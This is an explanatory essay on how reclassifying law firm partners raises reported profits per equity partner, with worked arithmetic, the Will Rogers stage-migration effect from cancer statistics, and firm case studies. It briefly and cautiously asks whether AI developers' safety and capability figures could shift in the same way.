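# Reclassifying law firm partners to raise reported profits, and whether AI developers can shift safety and capability figures the same way

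## Profits per equity partner and who counts as a partner

The legal press compares large law firms by profits per equity partner (PEP), which is a firm's net income for the year divided by its number of equity partners. Equity partners are part-owners who are paid mainly through a share of the profits. Most large firms now also have non-equity partners, who carry the same title but receive mainly a fixed amount, which the firm books as an expense. The PEP calculation does not count them as partners. A firm can therefore raise its PEP without earning more by reclassifying some equity partners as non-equity, even if their work, and perhaps their pay, stays the same.

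Outsiders also compare artificial intelligence (AI) developers using single figures for how capable and how safe their models are, and those figures, too, depend on what is counted. Law firms have been publicly ranked by profit since 1985, so there is a record of what happens to such a figure once careers and hiring depend on it.

### How a large firm earns and divides its money

A large law firm bills clients for its lawyers' work, mostly by the hour. It uses that money to pay for rent, support staff, and the salaries of its associates (the lawyers below partner rank) and non-equity partners. What remains, before income tax and interest, is the firm's net income. The American Lawyer, the US magazine that publishes the best-known ranking, calculates profits per equity partner by dividing net operating income by the number of equity partners, according to Binstock's *Snapshot of Economic Terminology*,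 a legal recruiter's glossary.

A hypothetical firm has revenue of $1 billion and costs of $600 million, including $60 million for 120 non-equity partners at $500,000 each. Its net income is $400 million, so with 200 equity partners its PEP is $2 million. Average compensation across all 320 partners is lower, at about $1.44 million ($460 million divided by 320). This average gets much less attention than PEP, although The American Lawyer's 2026 ranking includes it, according to the ABA Journal's *Am Law 100's gross revenue rankings show minor shifts*.

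PEP is an average, so it may not match what any partner earns. Some firms divide profits by seniority, which lawyers call lockstep, and others largely by the business each partner brings in, so two firms with the same PEP can pay their junior equity partners very differently.

The usual signs of ownership do not reliably distinguish equity partners from non-equity partners. An equity partner normally votes, puts capital into the firm and receives a Schedule K-1, the US tax form for a partner's share of income. But many non-equity partners also get a K-1, according to the ABA Journal's *New nonequity partners are sometimes stuck paying more health and tax costs*. Some contribute capital too. Stephen Embry, a lawyer who comments on the profession in Above the Law, a legal news site, cites a survey in which about a third of the sample had to do so. Accounts of voting rights differ: Binstock's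 glossary says non-equity partners have a vote, while Embry calls them partners in name only, with no say in decisions. Both are probably right about some firms. Comparing firms therefore requires a rule that does not depend on a partner's title or tax form.

### Where the rankings draw the line

The American Lawyer defines equity partners, in the 2009 wording that Binstock reproduces, as those who file a K-1 and "receive no more than half their compensation on a fixed-income basis". A partner with more than half of their pay fixed is non-equity, so at least half of an equity partner's pay for the year must vary, in practice with the firm's profits.

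The magazine applied the same 50 percent rule in a 2012 study of non-equity pay, which Above the Law's *New Data on Non Equity Partner Compensation* (2012) quotes at length. Average pay in the non-equity tier ranged from $100,000 at one firm to $1.53 million at another. Under the rule, the tier included both junior partners on their way up and senior partners on their way to retirement. It also included most newly arrived laterals (partners hired from rival firms), because they usually get guaranteed pay for anything from a few months to two or three years. Their own firms considered some of these people equity partners from the first day, with full voting rights. At Paul Hastings, new partners voted and contributed capital like everyone else, but drew largely fixed pay for their first two years.

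So the magazine's count and the firm's own count can differ even when nobody is trying to improve a figure. The difference can also change over time. When a profit share replaces a lateral hire's guaranteed pay, the lawyer enters the magazine's equity count without any change of status inside the firm.

Legal Business, a British magazine, defines equity partners more strictly. The methodology of its *Global 100* (2021) defines an equity partner as a full participant in the firm's profits. Partners with a fixed share of profits count as non-equity, as do laterals on probation, even if they vote. The magazine treats any profit shared with them as an expense and excludes it from net income. It then divides net income by the number of full-equity partners at the end of the financial year, so a partner who leaves the equity tier in the last month isn't counted for any of that year.

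Suppose a partner earns $400,000 fixed and $600,000 that varies with the firm's profits. The American Lawyer's rule makes this an equity partner because only 40 percent of the pay is fixed. Legal Business's rule ignores that percentage and requires full participation in profits. If the partner's arrangement falls short of that, the rule excludes the partner from the divisor and the full $1 million from net income. The same firm can therefore have two different PEPs for the same year without misreporting anything.

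Neither rule is obviously better. For comparing firms, it matters more that someone outside the firms wrote the rule and applies it to all of them. But a firm can still move a partner across the magazine's 50 percent line by changing the mix of fixed and variable pay in the partner's contract.

### What the figure is worth to a firm

Binstock describes PEP as the number on which firms and lateral candidates focus most, and adds that critics suspect some firms of gaming what they report. Much of the attention comes from the hiring market, because a partner with loyal clients can take them to a competitor, and a high PEP publicly signals what that competitor might pay. Lat argues in *Non-Equity Partnership Can Benefit Firms* that firms keep the equity partners who bring in business by paying them generously. A high PEP also makes a firm look strong to the rest of the market.

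Lat, a legal commentator and former lawyer at the New York firm Wachtell, dates the spread of non-equity partnership to the years after 1985, when The American Lawyer began publishing its rankings. Above the Law's 2012 article calls the tier "essentially a concocted category", in many cases made up so that firms could look better in the ranking. The timing fits this explanation, but it also fits one that Embry gives. In the 1980s firms had taken on large classes of associates, many of whom were good at the work but not at finding clients, and the firms wanted to keep them without giving them a share of the profits. Embry treats the two motives as compatible, since having fewer owners also meant a larger share for each.

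Firms have other reasons for keeping a non-equity tier, and several are sound. Clients pay more per hour for a partner than for an associate, and the title helps a lawyer who is trying to attract clients. The tier also lets a firm try out a lawyer hired from another firm before making a commitment that is hard to undo, and it gives ageing owners a way to slow down. Bruce MacEwen, a consultant whom Lat interviewed, points out that elite consulting firms and investment banks may have eight to ten ranks and that nobody thinks this odd.

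A non-equity tier can also increase profits by bringing in more money from clients. It does this through leverage, the number of other lawyers per equity partner. Strom (2026), in *Simpson Thacher Bucks Industry as Equity Partner Ranks Swell*, explains that an owner with six salaried lawyers will generally make more than an owner with four, and more still if some of the six bill at partner rates. But Thomson Reuters' *Two Tiered Partnerships* notes that the firm still owes these lawyers their fixed pay when work dries up, which reduces the owners' profits.

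For these reasons, the size of the non-equity tier is poor evidence of manipulation. A firm that hires fifty non-equity partners because clients want them may end the year with the same ratio of owners to other partners as a firm that demotes fifty owners to raise its average profits. Strom, a Bloomberg Law columnist who thinks firms are short-sighted to restrict equity so tightly, attributes the slow growth in the number of owners only "partly" to firms wanting to boost average profits, which seems about right.

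### The position in 2026

The Am Law 100, The American Lawyer's main list, covers the hundred US firms with the highest revenue. Their average PEP for 2025 was $3,588,162, according to Above the Law's *2025 Was Hella Profitable For Biglaw* (2026), which takes the figure from ALM, the magazine's publisher. The average rose 14 percent. Above the Law's *The 2026 Am Law 100 Is Out, And Surprise* (2026) adds that seventy firms grew their PEP by at least 10 percent and only two reported a decline. Revenue per lawyer, which does not depend on who is a partner, rose 8.7 percent.

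In aggregate, the 14 percent rise in profits per equity partner in 2025 came from higher profits, since the number of equity partners also grew. The trade site LawFuel's *$12 Million Paydays, a $10 Billion Firm, and Biglaw's Best Run* (2026) reports from the same ranking that net income rose 16.3 percent, the number of equity partners 2 percent and the number of non-equity partners nearly 7 percent. Dividing 1.163 by 1.02 gives 1.14, which matches the 14 percent rise. The growth in equity partners would on its own have lowered the average slightly. These totals cannot show what happened inside each firm, because the 2 percent is the net result of promotions, lateral hires, retirements and de-equitizations (moves of existing equity partners into the non-equity tier).

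Growth in the number of equity partners was even lower in other surveys. The ABA Journal's *Equity partner profits jump 13.7% in first half of 2025* reports a Wells Fargo survey of mostly larger firms in which the number of equity partners rose 0.7 percent over a year while net income rose 14.5 percent. *Will Big Law Firms Actually Grow Their Equity Ranks in 2026?* (2025), an American Lawyer article reprinted by Mayer Brown, reports that the number of equity partners at the two hundred largest firms fell 0.5 percent in the first nine months of 2025, while the non-equity tier grew 6 percent. The samples and periods differ, which may explain the different results.

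The same article cites a Citi survey in which 82 percent of large-firm leaders said they planned to add equity partners over the next two years. From 2019 through 2024, however, equity ranks at large firms grew by an average of only 0.7 percent a year. One consultant attributed the caution to the fact that making someone an owner commits a large share of the profits to one person. The consultant added that some leaders who answer such surveys also want to tell associates and potential lateral hires that equity partnership is open to them.

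Non-equity partners now make up 52.1 percent of partners on average across the Am Law 100, and 92.4 percent at the firm with the highest share, according to Above the Law's *What Even Is A Biglaw Partner These Days?* (2026). Lat reports that the average was 49.4 percent in 2023. *Is Your Firm a Pyramid or a Diamond* (2019), from MacEwen's consultancy Adam Smith, Esq., used ALM data to show that equity partners fell from 78 to 56 percent of all partners over about two decades. These figures come from separate articles and may not all use the same method, but together they show the equity share falling. Only ten Am Law 100 firms still have a single partnership tier, according to Above the Law's *Equity Partners Are Becoming Passe* (2026).

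Non-equity partners are also doing a larger share of partners' work. Using Thomson Reuters data, Miranda (2026) found in *Q2 2026 LFFI analysis* that non-equity partners at the average firm worked a record 0.91 hours for every hour equity partners worked in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 0.50 around the 2008 financial crisis. However, moving an owner into the non-equity tier raises this ratio even if nobody works more or less, because that lawyer's hours move too.

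### The question for AI developers

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

PEP became a target when firms began using it to recruit. It is still informative, since a firm cannot reach $12 million a partner by relabelling alone, but a reader who sees it rise now has to check whether the firm changed who counts as an equity partner. The reader can look up the rule for who counts, which a magazine wrote and applies to every firm in its ranking. AI developers, by contrast, usually write the definitions themselves. Even on a public benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, a developer can choose how many attempts the model gets. A developer also decides what level of dangerous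 ability calls for more protection in its safety framework, the published rules linking what a model can do to the safeguards it must have. Can a developer's safety and capability figures shift as PEP does, and would outsiders be able to tell?

Comparing AI developers to law firms is an argument by analogy. There seems to be no established literature connecting partner counts with AI reporting, and nothing a law firm did is evidence about any developer's conduct. If anything carries over, it is the arithmetic of averages, which can change when members are moved to another category.

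## Calculating what a reclassification does to an average

When a firm moves an equity partner onto a salary, it has one fewer owner to divide its profits among, but also less profit to divide, because the new salary is an expense. PEP can therefore go up or down, and some short algebra shows which.

### The condition for a rise

Call the firm's net income P and its number of equity partners N, so that PEP is P/N. The firm moves one equity partner into the non-equity tier at a fixed salary s. Net income drops to P − s, the number of equity partners drops to N − 1, and the new PEP is:

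(P − s)/(N − 1)

This is larger than P/N exactly when N(P − s) is larger than P(N − 1). Multiplying out and cancelling NP from both sides leaves Ns < P, which is the same as s < P/N. PEP therefore rises if the partner's new salary is below the old PEP and falls if the salary is above it. Subtracting the old PEP from the new one gives the size of the change:

(P/N − s)/(N − 1)

Moving one equity partner to a salary raises PEP by the old average minus that salary, divided by the number of equity partners who remain. At a firm with 100 equity partners and a PEP of $2 million, moving one partner to a salary of $0.8 million adds about $12,100 to PEP. At a firm with ten equity partners and the same PEP, it adds about $133,000.

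The formula does not include the fees the partner brings in. As long as the clients stay, only the partner's pay matters, so moving a partner on modest pay raises PEP whether or not that partner is productive.

Many partners can also fall below the cutoff, because a few very high earners pull the average up. Mark Herrmann, an in-house lawyer, writes in Above the Law that a firm's best-paid partner can receive 24 times as much as its worst-paid. With a spread like that, most of the owners may earn less than the PEP.

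Promotions have the opposite effect. If the 100-partner firm promotes someone who earns $0.5 million to owner without changing their pay, its PEP falls by about $14,900. A firm that watches its PEP closely therefore has a reason to delay such a promotion, even when the lawyer deserves it and it would cost the other owners nothing.

### A firm with 150 partners

Suppose 100 equity partners share $200 million, which makes PEP $2.0 million. Twenty of them draw $0.8 million each, or $16 million in total. The other 80 share the remaining $184 million, an average of $2.3 million each. The firm also has 50 non-equity partners, who earn $0.5 million each.

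The firm now moves the 20 lower-paid owners into the non-equity tier and keeps their pay at $0.8 million each. Net income falls to $184 million, and dividing by 80 gives a PEP of $2.3 million, a rise of 15 percent. The 80 remaining owners also averaged $2.3 million before the change.

The non-equity average also rises, from $0.5 million to about $0.59 million, because that tier now has 70 members who earn $41 million between them. The average across all 150 partners stays at $1.5 million, since the same people receive the same $225 million. Both tiers' averages can rise without changing the overall average because a larger share of the partners is now in the lower-paid tier. Owners made up two-thirds of the partners before the move and just over half after it, and this shift exactly offsets the rise in the two averages.

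Moving k partners at an average salary s raises PEP by k(P/N − s)/(N − k), which here is 20 × $1.2 million / 80, or $0.3 million. If the firm moves the 20 one at a time, the gain grows from about $12,100 for the first to about $18,500 for the twentieth, because each move widens the gap between PEP and salary and leaves fewer owners to divide it among.

The cutoff rises with the average. An owner who earns $2.1 million was above the average at the start but is now below it, so reclassifying that person would raise PEP a little further. Arithmetically, the firm could repeat this until only its highest-paid owners were left, although partners with valuable clients would presumably leave the firm before then.

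### The Will Rogers phenomenon

Statisticians call this effect the Will Rogers phenomenon, after the American comedian. In a joke attributed to him, people who left Oklahoma for California in the 1930s raised the average intelligence of both states. The attribution is doubtful because it dates from decades after his death. For both averages to rise, the migrants must be less intelligent than the average Oklahoman but more intelligent than the average Californian. The 20 partners meet the same condition, because their $0.8 million lies between the two tiers' averages of $0.5 million and $2.0 million. If they had earned less than $0.5 million, PEP would still have risen, but the non-equity average would have fallen.

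The name comes from a medical paper, *The Will Rogers Phenomenon* (Feinstein, Sosin and Wells, 1985), which compared lung cancer patients first treated in 1977 with patients treated at the same institutions between 1953 and 1964. Doctors sort patients into stages by tumour size and how far the cancer has spread. The 1977 patients were more likely to survive six months, both overall and within each of the three main stages, which looks like good evidence that treatment had improved.

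But the 1977 patients had also undergone many new kinds of scan. The scans revealed spread that doctors in the 1950s would have missed, so many patients moved from a "good" stage to a "bad" one. These patients were sicker than the others in the good stage but healthier than the others in the bad stage, so moving them raised the survival rate in both without changing any patient's outcome.

The effect is easiest to see when doctors stage the same patients twice. Oke and Fanshawe's *Cancer statistics* gives the study's figures for 131 patients, staged with the old methods and then with the new ones. The old methods put 67 patients in stages I and II. The new methods kept 42 of them there and moved the other 25 to stage III. Six-month survival was 84 percent among the 42 and 56 percent among the 25. The 64 patients already in stage III had a survival rate of 36 percent, so adding the 25 raised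 the stage III rate to 42 percent.

The survival rate in stages I and II rose to 84 percent from the 76 percent that Oke and Fanshawe report, although their figures for the two subgroups average about 74 percent. Those figures imply that about 55 percent of all 131 patients survived under either staging.

Stage migration cannot explain why the 1977 group also had better survival as a whole, because moving patients between stages does not change the survival of the whole group. Feinstein and colleagues point to a "zero-time shift" to explain this improvement. Doctors had caught the disease earlier in the 1977 group, so the six months started sooner.

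The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress, illustrates the problem in *Progress in Extending Survival From 1950 to 1982* (1987) with an imaginary cancer that always kills patients ten years after it begins. If doctors find the cancer in the sixth year, patients live about four more years, so few survive five years after diagnosis. If doctors find it at a checkup in the fourth year, most patients survive that long, but all still die in year ten.

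Feinstein and colleagues then grouped both sets of patients by their symptoms, which new scanners do not change. This was a constant definition, meaning the same rule for what counts in both periods. Grouped this way, the 1977 patients and the earlier ones had similar survival rates.

A 1990 follow-up study by Pfister, Feinstein and others again staged the same lung cancer patients with old and new information. *The «Will Rogers Effect» on Stage Grading* (Testa, Nahum and colleagues, 1999) reports the results. Under a three-stage system, 15 percent of patients migrated to a different stage, and six-month survival rose from 83 to 89 percent in stage I, from 61 to 62 percent in stage II and from 39 to 44 percent in stage III. A newer system with five stages has more boundaries to cross, and 25 percent of patients migrated under it.

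Using the median, the value for the middle patient, doesn't prevent the effect either. In the five-stage system, restaging alone lengthened median survival in stage I from 31.6 to 46.9 months. A magazine that ranked firms by median owner pay instead of the average would have a similar problem, because removing the lowest-paid owners moves the middle of the list up.

The new stages were more accurate than the old ones, so doctors had good reason to use them, and none of this involved manipulation. A well-intentioned change of classification can make a comparison over time just as misleading as a change meant to mislead.

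Stage migration still happens. *Real-world use of PSMA imaging in metastatic castration-sensitive prostate cancer* (2026) tracked the use of a more sensitive scan among patients whose prostate cancer had already spread when they entered the study. Its use rose from 8 to 62 percent between 2016 and 2021. Median survival was 78.3 months for patients staged with the new scan and 40.0 months for the rest, a gap the study attributes to stage migration. It also advises caution because doctors had followed the patients with the new scan for less time.

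All of these patients had cancer that had spread, so a reader can't tell from their figures alone how many of them older scans would have put in the group without spread. Someone who sees only a firm's PEP has the same problem, because PEP is an average for equity partners and gives no information about the other partners.

### Pay cuts and departures

Nobody gained or lost from the de-equitization in the 150-partner example, because the 20 partners kept their pay. In other de-equitizations, the firm may cut a partner's pay at the time of the move, or the partner may leave altogether. PEP can rise in all three cases.

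If the firm reclassifies the 20 partners and also cuts their pay from $0.8 million to $0.5 million, net income is $190 million and PEP rises by $375,000 to $2.375 million. The relabelling accounts for $300,000 of that rise. The other $75,000 is a real gain for the remaining owners, at the expense of the 20. If the firm cut the pay of the 20 but kept them as owners, PEP would stay at $2.0 million, because the same profit would still be divided among the same number of people.

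When a partner leaves, the firm also loses the partner's clients. Suppose the 20 leave and the firm loses $1.2 million of profit for each of them, counted before their own pay. Net income falls by $24 million to $176 million, and PEP rises 10 percent to $2.2 million. But the 80 who stay averaged $2.3 million before, so they now earn $100,000 less on average.

This happens whenever the profit lost with each departing partner is more than that partner drew ($0.8 million here) but less than the old PEP ($2.0 million). If that lost profit is less than the partner drew, the remaining owners really are better off.

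| | PEP | Average pay of the 80 who stay as owners | Non-equity average | All-partner average | Total partners | Total partner income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | $2.0m | $2.3m | $0.5m | $1.5m | 150 | $225m |
| 20 relabelled, same pay | $2.3m | $2.3m | $0.59m | $1.5m | 150 | $225m |
| 20 relabelled, pay cut to $0.5m | $2.375m | $2.375m | $0.5m | $1.5m | 150 | $225m |
| 20 leave, with $24m of profit | $2.2m | $2.2m | $0.5m | $1.55m | 130 | $201m |

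The second column shows who benefited, but firms do not normally publish it because it requires tracking the same 80 people from one year to the next. In the other columns, a fall in total partners and total partner income points to the departure. The two relabelling cases differ in those columns only in their averages for the two tiers. The all-partner average does not distinguish them because it stays the same when the money from a pay cut goes to other partners.

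Departures seem to have mattered a good deal. According to The American Lawyer, in the decade after the 2007–08 financial crisis leading firms kept promoting partners at the same rate but shed their less profitable practices and partners. Profit per partner rose, as a student's grade average does when the student drops their weakest classes. The comparison fits relabelling less well, because a partner relabelled at unchanged pay stays at the firm and does the same work.

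### Partners just below the 50 percent line

The 20 partners in the example moved from a share of the profits to a fixed salary. A much smaller change would be enough to reclassify them under The American Lawyer's rule, which counts partners as non-equity if more than half of their pay is fixed.

Herrmann describes "hybrid" partners, who receive part of their pay as a fixed amount and part as a share of profits. A new hybrid partner might start with 90 percent fixed and 10 percent from profits, move to an even split after some years, and end with 10 percent fixed and 90 percent from profits. This lets junior partners feel that they are advancing and gives the firm some choice about when they cross the magazine's threshold. Herrmann suggests that a firm could keep partners at 49 percent from profits for many years, leaving them fairly content but outside the PEP calculation. Herrmann names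 no firm that does this, so the example is better read as showing a weakness in the rule than as evidence of what firms do.

In the 150-partner example, a small change to contracts is enough to raise PEP. Suppose that each of the 20 lower-paid owners receives $400,000 in fixed pay and $400,000 from profits. They count as equity partners because no more than half of their pay is fixed. The firm then rewrites their contracts so that $408,000 is fixed and $392,000 depends on profits. Now 51 percent of their pay is fixed, so they count as non-equity partners. If the calculation treats all of their pay as an expense, PEP rises from $2.0 million to $2.3 million, although the firm has changed the form of only $8,000 of pay per person, or $160,000 in total.

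The partners would barely notice the change. If a bad year cut the profit-linked part of their pay by a fifth, they would lose $78,400 under the new contract instead of $80,000 under the old one.

Any rule with a sharp cutoff has this weakness, and changing the percentage would only move the point where partners cluster. A rule could instead count each partner as a fraction of an owner, so that someone who gets 49 percent of their pay from profits counts as 0.49. Small changes in a contract would then have small effects. But outsiders would need to know every partner's pay mix to check the figure, whereas a headcount is fairly easy to verify.

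### Totals that relabelling cannot change

Moving someone from one group to another cannot change a total that includes both groups, but it can change the figure for either group alone. Testa and colleagues note that stage migration improves survival within each stage but does not affect the survival rate of all the patients together. *What Does Standard 5.8 Measure?* (Androutsopoulou, Zotos and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 16,800 lung cancer patients whose examined lymph nodes showed no cancer. Survival was better among patients whose doctors had examined more nodes, up to roughly 11 to 16, and the researchers attributed this to fewer staging errors, not to any effect of treatment.

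The total has to include everyone who might move between groups. As a presidential candidate, Rudy Giuliani compared an 82 percent chance of surviving prostate cancer in the United States with 44 percent in England. American doctors found most cases by screening, which also detects many tumours that would never have caused harm, so people moved from "healthy" to "cancer patient". This changes even a total for all cancer patients. Deaths from prostate cancer as a share of all men do not depend on who has a diagnosis, and Oke and Fanshawe report that these were almost the same in the two countries, at 26 per 100,000 men in the United States and 27 in Britain. They add that death rates also have drawbacks, since many of the deaths come from cases diagnosed years earlier.

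For a law firm, the first such total is the combined income of all partners, which is net income plus the pay of the non-equity partners. In the example, it is $225 million before and after the relabelling. Net income alone does not work, because it falls from $200 million to $184 million when the 20 salaries become an expense. A firm whose PEP rises while its net income falls must have fewer equity partners, though in a good year ordinary growth can hide the drop in net income.

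The second is the total number of equity and non-equity partners, which stays at 150. Dividing total income by total partners gives the all-partner average. A firm can still change that average by changing who is called a partner. If the example firm made 30 associates who earn $0.4 million each non-equity partners, its all-partner average would fall from $1.5 million to about $1.32 million, while PEP would not change. If it instead took the title from its original 50 non-equity partners, the all-partner average would rise to $2.0 million.

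Revenue per lawyer has the broadest denominator, since it includes equity partners, non-equity partners and associates. If the example firm has 600 lawyers and revenue of $600 million, its revenue per lawyer is $1 million, whatever titles those lawyers hold. The figure can still change when lawyers leave, and it rises if those leaving bring in less revenue than average. It also excludes costs, so a firm that overpays for new partners may report higher revenue per lawyer in a year when its owners earn less.

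## What happened at law firms, and what exposed it

Many large firms shrank their equity tiers, and PEP rose faster at those firms than at others. It is harder to say how much of the difference came from dividing profits by fewer owners, because the firms that cut also differed in other ways. The inflated figures that became public were exposed when somebody compared the numbers firms had given a magazine with numbers from another source.

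### Firms that cut their equity share

The American Lawyer compared 97 large firms in fiscal 2002 and fiscal 2012, according to the ABA Journal's *Partner profits rise as law firms cut equity partners, statistics confirm*. Equity partners fell from 27.8 to 23.7 percent of all lawyers at the average firm. Profits per equity partner (PEP) rose by an average of 100.7 percent at the 43 firms that cut this share the most, compared with 74.5 percent at the other 54. If a firm from each group had started with the same PEP, the one that cut more would have finished about 15 percent ahead.

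Some of that lead probably has nothing to do with reclassification. The magazine measured equity partners as a share of all lawyers, and that share falls when a firm hires associates as well as when it demotes equity partners. Firms that win a lot of work tend to hire, and their profits rise too. The 97 firms were also all in the top 100 in 2012, so the comparison leaves out any firm that cut its equity tier and then collapsed.

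Jenner & Block, a Chicago firm, was the magazine's main example. Its equity share fell from 40.9 to 25.5 percent, and its PEP rose almost 155 percent. The lower share alone would have raised PEP by about 60 percent, so net income per lawyer must also have risen by about 59 percent. The American Lawyer thought the firm had probably reduced its equity share on purpose. Susan Levy, the managing partner, replied that the firm had moved to two tiers ten years earlier and had a long history of partners leaving for public service or jobs at companies. Both accounts could be true, and the totals do not show how many of the former equity partners had left and how many had stayed on salary.

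The magazine also changed how it counted during the decade. LexBlog's *2013 AmLaw 100/200 Financial Reporting Preview* (2013) explains that the rankings had mostly used each firm's head count on 31 August, but used the calendar-year average from fiscal 2010. If a firm with net income of $210 million had 110 equity partners until the end of June and 100 afterwards, its PEP would be $2.1 million under the old rule and $2.0 million under the new one.

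LexBlog warned that growth rates spanning the change in method would be slightly off. At Cleary Gottlieb, for example, revenue rose 9 percent in 2010 while revenue per lawyer fell 5 percent. Those figures imply about 14 percent more lawyers, but an outsider can't tell how much of that increase came from hiring and how much from the new method. The change affected both groups in the 2002–2012 comparison, so it probably had little effect on the gap between them.

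### Prestige and the choice of one tier or two

*An Empirical Study of Single-Tier versus Two-Tier Partnerships*, by the law professor Henderson (2006), found that among the two hundred largest US firms in 2003, average PEP was about $1.05 million at the 42 firms with one tier of partners and $0.68 million at the 158 with two. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a second tier reliably made the owners richer. The gap appeared even though PEP favours two-tier firms, since it leaves out their lower-paid partners but counts every partner at a single-tier firm.

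Many single-tier firms were in New York, where legal work pays best, so Henderson sorted the firms by the share of their lawyers in New York and eight large foreign markets. Single-tier firms had higher average profits per partner in all four groups. Among firms with more than half of their lawyers in those cities, single-tier firms averaged $1.49 million and two-tier firms $1.11 million. Leverage did not explain the gap either, because the single-tier firms had fewer lawyers per equity partner.

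The gap disappeared when Henderson controlled for prestige in a regression covering 131 firms. Associates had rated their own firms' prestige on a five-point scale. With the other factors held constant, having two tiers was associated with a PEP about $20,000 higher, well within the estimate's margin of error. Each extra point of prestige was associated with a PEP about $273,000 higher.

Henderson's explanation is that clients of a very prestigious firm are loyal to the firm, so partners who leave cannot take much business with them, and the firm can share profits fairly evenly. At other firms, clients follow individual lawyers, who can demand more money by threatening to leave. A second tier lets the firm pay them more. On this account, the less profitable firms had two tiers because they needed them, not because the second tier reduced their profits.

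However, controlling for prestige could hide part of any effect the tiers have on profits. Associates read the rankings, and a high PEP probably makes them think better of their own firm.

Firms that switched offer a more direct test. Henderson followed 49 firms that had a single tier in 1994, 25 of which had added a second by 2003. Average PEP rose from $409,200 to $906,200 (121 percent) at those 25, and from $657,292 to $1,226,250 (87 percent) at the 24 that kept one tier. PEP at the firms that switched rose more in percentage terms but less in dollars, from a much lower starting point. After adjusting for starting position and location, Henderson found only modest evidence that switching was associated with larger gains in PEP, and suggested that the main benefit might be keeping the firm together. Even a modest gain is weak evidence of a better business, because dividing profits by fewer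 partners can raise PEP on its own.

The same law review published a reply from a partner at a two-tier firm. Dolinko (2006), in *A Comment on Professor Henderson's Empirical Study of Single-Tier versus Two-Tier Partnerships*, agreed about prestige but objected to the measure of leverage. Henderson had followed The American Lawyer in dividing all lawyers by equity partners, so moving an owner into the second tier raises leverage as well as PEP. If the 150-partner firm described earlier, which has 600 lawyers, relabelled 20 owners, its leverage would rise from 6 to 7.5 without any change in who works for whom. Dolinko expected that if leverage were measured as associates per partner, counting both kinds of partner, single-tier firms would have at least as much of it as two-tier firms. Dolinko gave no figures for this, but the objection to the definition is a good one.

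On PEP itself the two largely agreed, and Dolinko pointed out that a higher published figure also helps a firm attract merger candidates.

### The reasons firms give

Henderson documents that consultants and managing partners have been fairly open about the financial motive for moving to two tiers. They usually argue that when a firm divides profits by seniority, partners who bring in a lot of business subsidize those who bring in little, and that putting the second group on salaries ends the subsidy.

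A firm could also end it by reducing those partners' shares of the profit and leaving them as owners, which would not change PEP. But owners normally vote, and if most of them benefit from an even split, the few who bring in the clients may not be able to change it. Moving the other partners to a second tier reduces their voting power as well as their claim on profits, which is a real reason to change their tier and not only their pay.

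Firms also want to keep specialists who bring in few clients. Dolinko argues that clients benefit too, because they get better value from such a lawyer than from a cheaper associate who takes longer. When Latham & Watkins added a second tier in the 1990s, a partner there said clients were demanding that experienced people stay on their work.

Another reason, Strom reports, is that firm leaders want more time to judge who belongs in the equity tier. Michael Gerstenzang, Cleary's managing partner, said the firm's new tier would "create more opportunities for people to become equity partners". Some consultants think this delay is the problem with the arrangement, because making a likeable associate a non-equity partner is easier than turning them down, so firms promote too many. Demoting an owner can also go badly, because colleagues may stop sending that person work.

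### Firms whose equity tiers shrank in 2024

Hogan Lovells explained its 2024 results in unusual detail. According to Bloomberg Law's *Hogan Lovells Tops $3 Million in Partner Profits as Tier Shrinks* (2025), the number of equity partners fell from 361 to 325, while the number of non-equity partners rose from 418 to 487. Net income was roughly flat, but PEP rose 12 percent and passed $3 million for the first time. Miguel Zaldivar, the chief executive, said the firm had persuaded partners who were missing performance standards or planning their succession to move into the non-equity tier.

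Dividing the same net income by 325 instead of 361 raises PEP by 11 percent, so having fewer owners accounts for nearly all of the rise. Net income was flat after the firm had deducted the moved partners' new salaries, so the flat figure doesn't mean the business stood still. Assuming all 36 moved and earned $1 million each, PEP would have risen by 4 or 5 percent if they had stayed in the equity tier at that pay.

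Three other firms reported large rises in PEP with fewer equity partners. Polsinelli's figures, reported in 2024, come from *Law Firm Partner De-Equitizations Expected to Continue Into 2025*, an article on the industry site Legal.io. Mayer Brown (2025) and Proskauer published theirs on their own websites, in articles about their 2024 results. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the first two.

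| Firm | Change in equity partners | Change in PEP | Change in PEP if net income had stayed flat | Implied change in net income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polsinelli | −15% | +31% | +18% | +11% |
| Proskauer | −7% | +23.7% | +8% | +15% |
| Mayer Brown | −9.9% | +14.3% | +11% | +3% |
| Hogan Lovells | −10% | +12% | +11% | +1% |

An equity tier can shrink because partners leave or retire, as well as because the firm relabels them. Polsinelli said that "some de-equitizations and retirements" were part of the reason for its decline. Mayer Brown had separated from its operations in Hong Kong and Mexico City, and its total head count fell 6.6 percent, so some of its equity partners had left along with their clients. Proskauer's non-equity tier shrank too, which suggests departures more than demotions. Hogan Lovells is the clearest case of relabelling among the four, because its chief executive said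 it had relabelled partners and its non-equity tier grew by 69.

### Simpson Thacher and Freshfields

Simpson Thacher & Bartlett raised its PEP without shrinking its equity tier. Strom reports that the firm introduced non-equity partners in 2018 and that its PEP had more than doubled by 2025, to nearly $8.6 million, after growing by about 55 percent from 2010 to 2018. In 2025 the firm added 25 equity partners, a 12 percent increase that brought the total to 229. It had taken 14 years to add the previous 25.

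Demotions cannot explain that record. Leverage rose from four to nearly seven over the same period, and New York firms in general did very well in those years. In 2024, for example, PEP rose more than 13 percent at Cravath, which had recently added a second tier, and about 26 percent at Davis Polk, which had consulted its partners about restructuring their pay. The article with those figures, which Mayer Brown (2025) reprinted, cautions that the causes are hard to separate.

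A firm can also keep its equity tier small by giving non-equity partnerships to lawyers who would once have become owners. Simpson Thacher had 149 non-equity partners in 2025, nearly three times as many as in 2022. Nobody outside the firm can say how many of them would have been owners under the old system. The firm did not respond when Strom asked how many of its new equity partners had come from the non-equity tier.

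Freshfields, a London-based firm, had only equity partners until 2026, according to Above the Law's *Top Global Biglaw Firm Announces Nonequity Partnership Tier, Expands Lockstep Compensation* (2026). LawFuel's *Sidley Just Made 52 Partners* (2026) counts it among eleven elite firms that have created a salaried partner role since Cravath did so in November 2023. Alan Mason, Freshfields' global managing partner, told Bloomberg Law that the firm had looked at where it needed "more flexibility compared to market changes". Bloomberg Law's *Freshfields US Partner Pay Cracks $17 Million After Reset* (2026) describes Freshfields as trying to pay its leading US partners $17 million or more while still drawing on one global profit pool.

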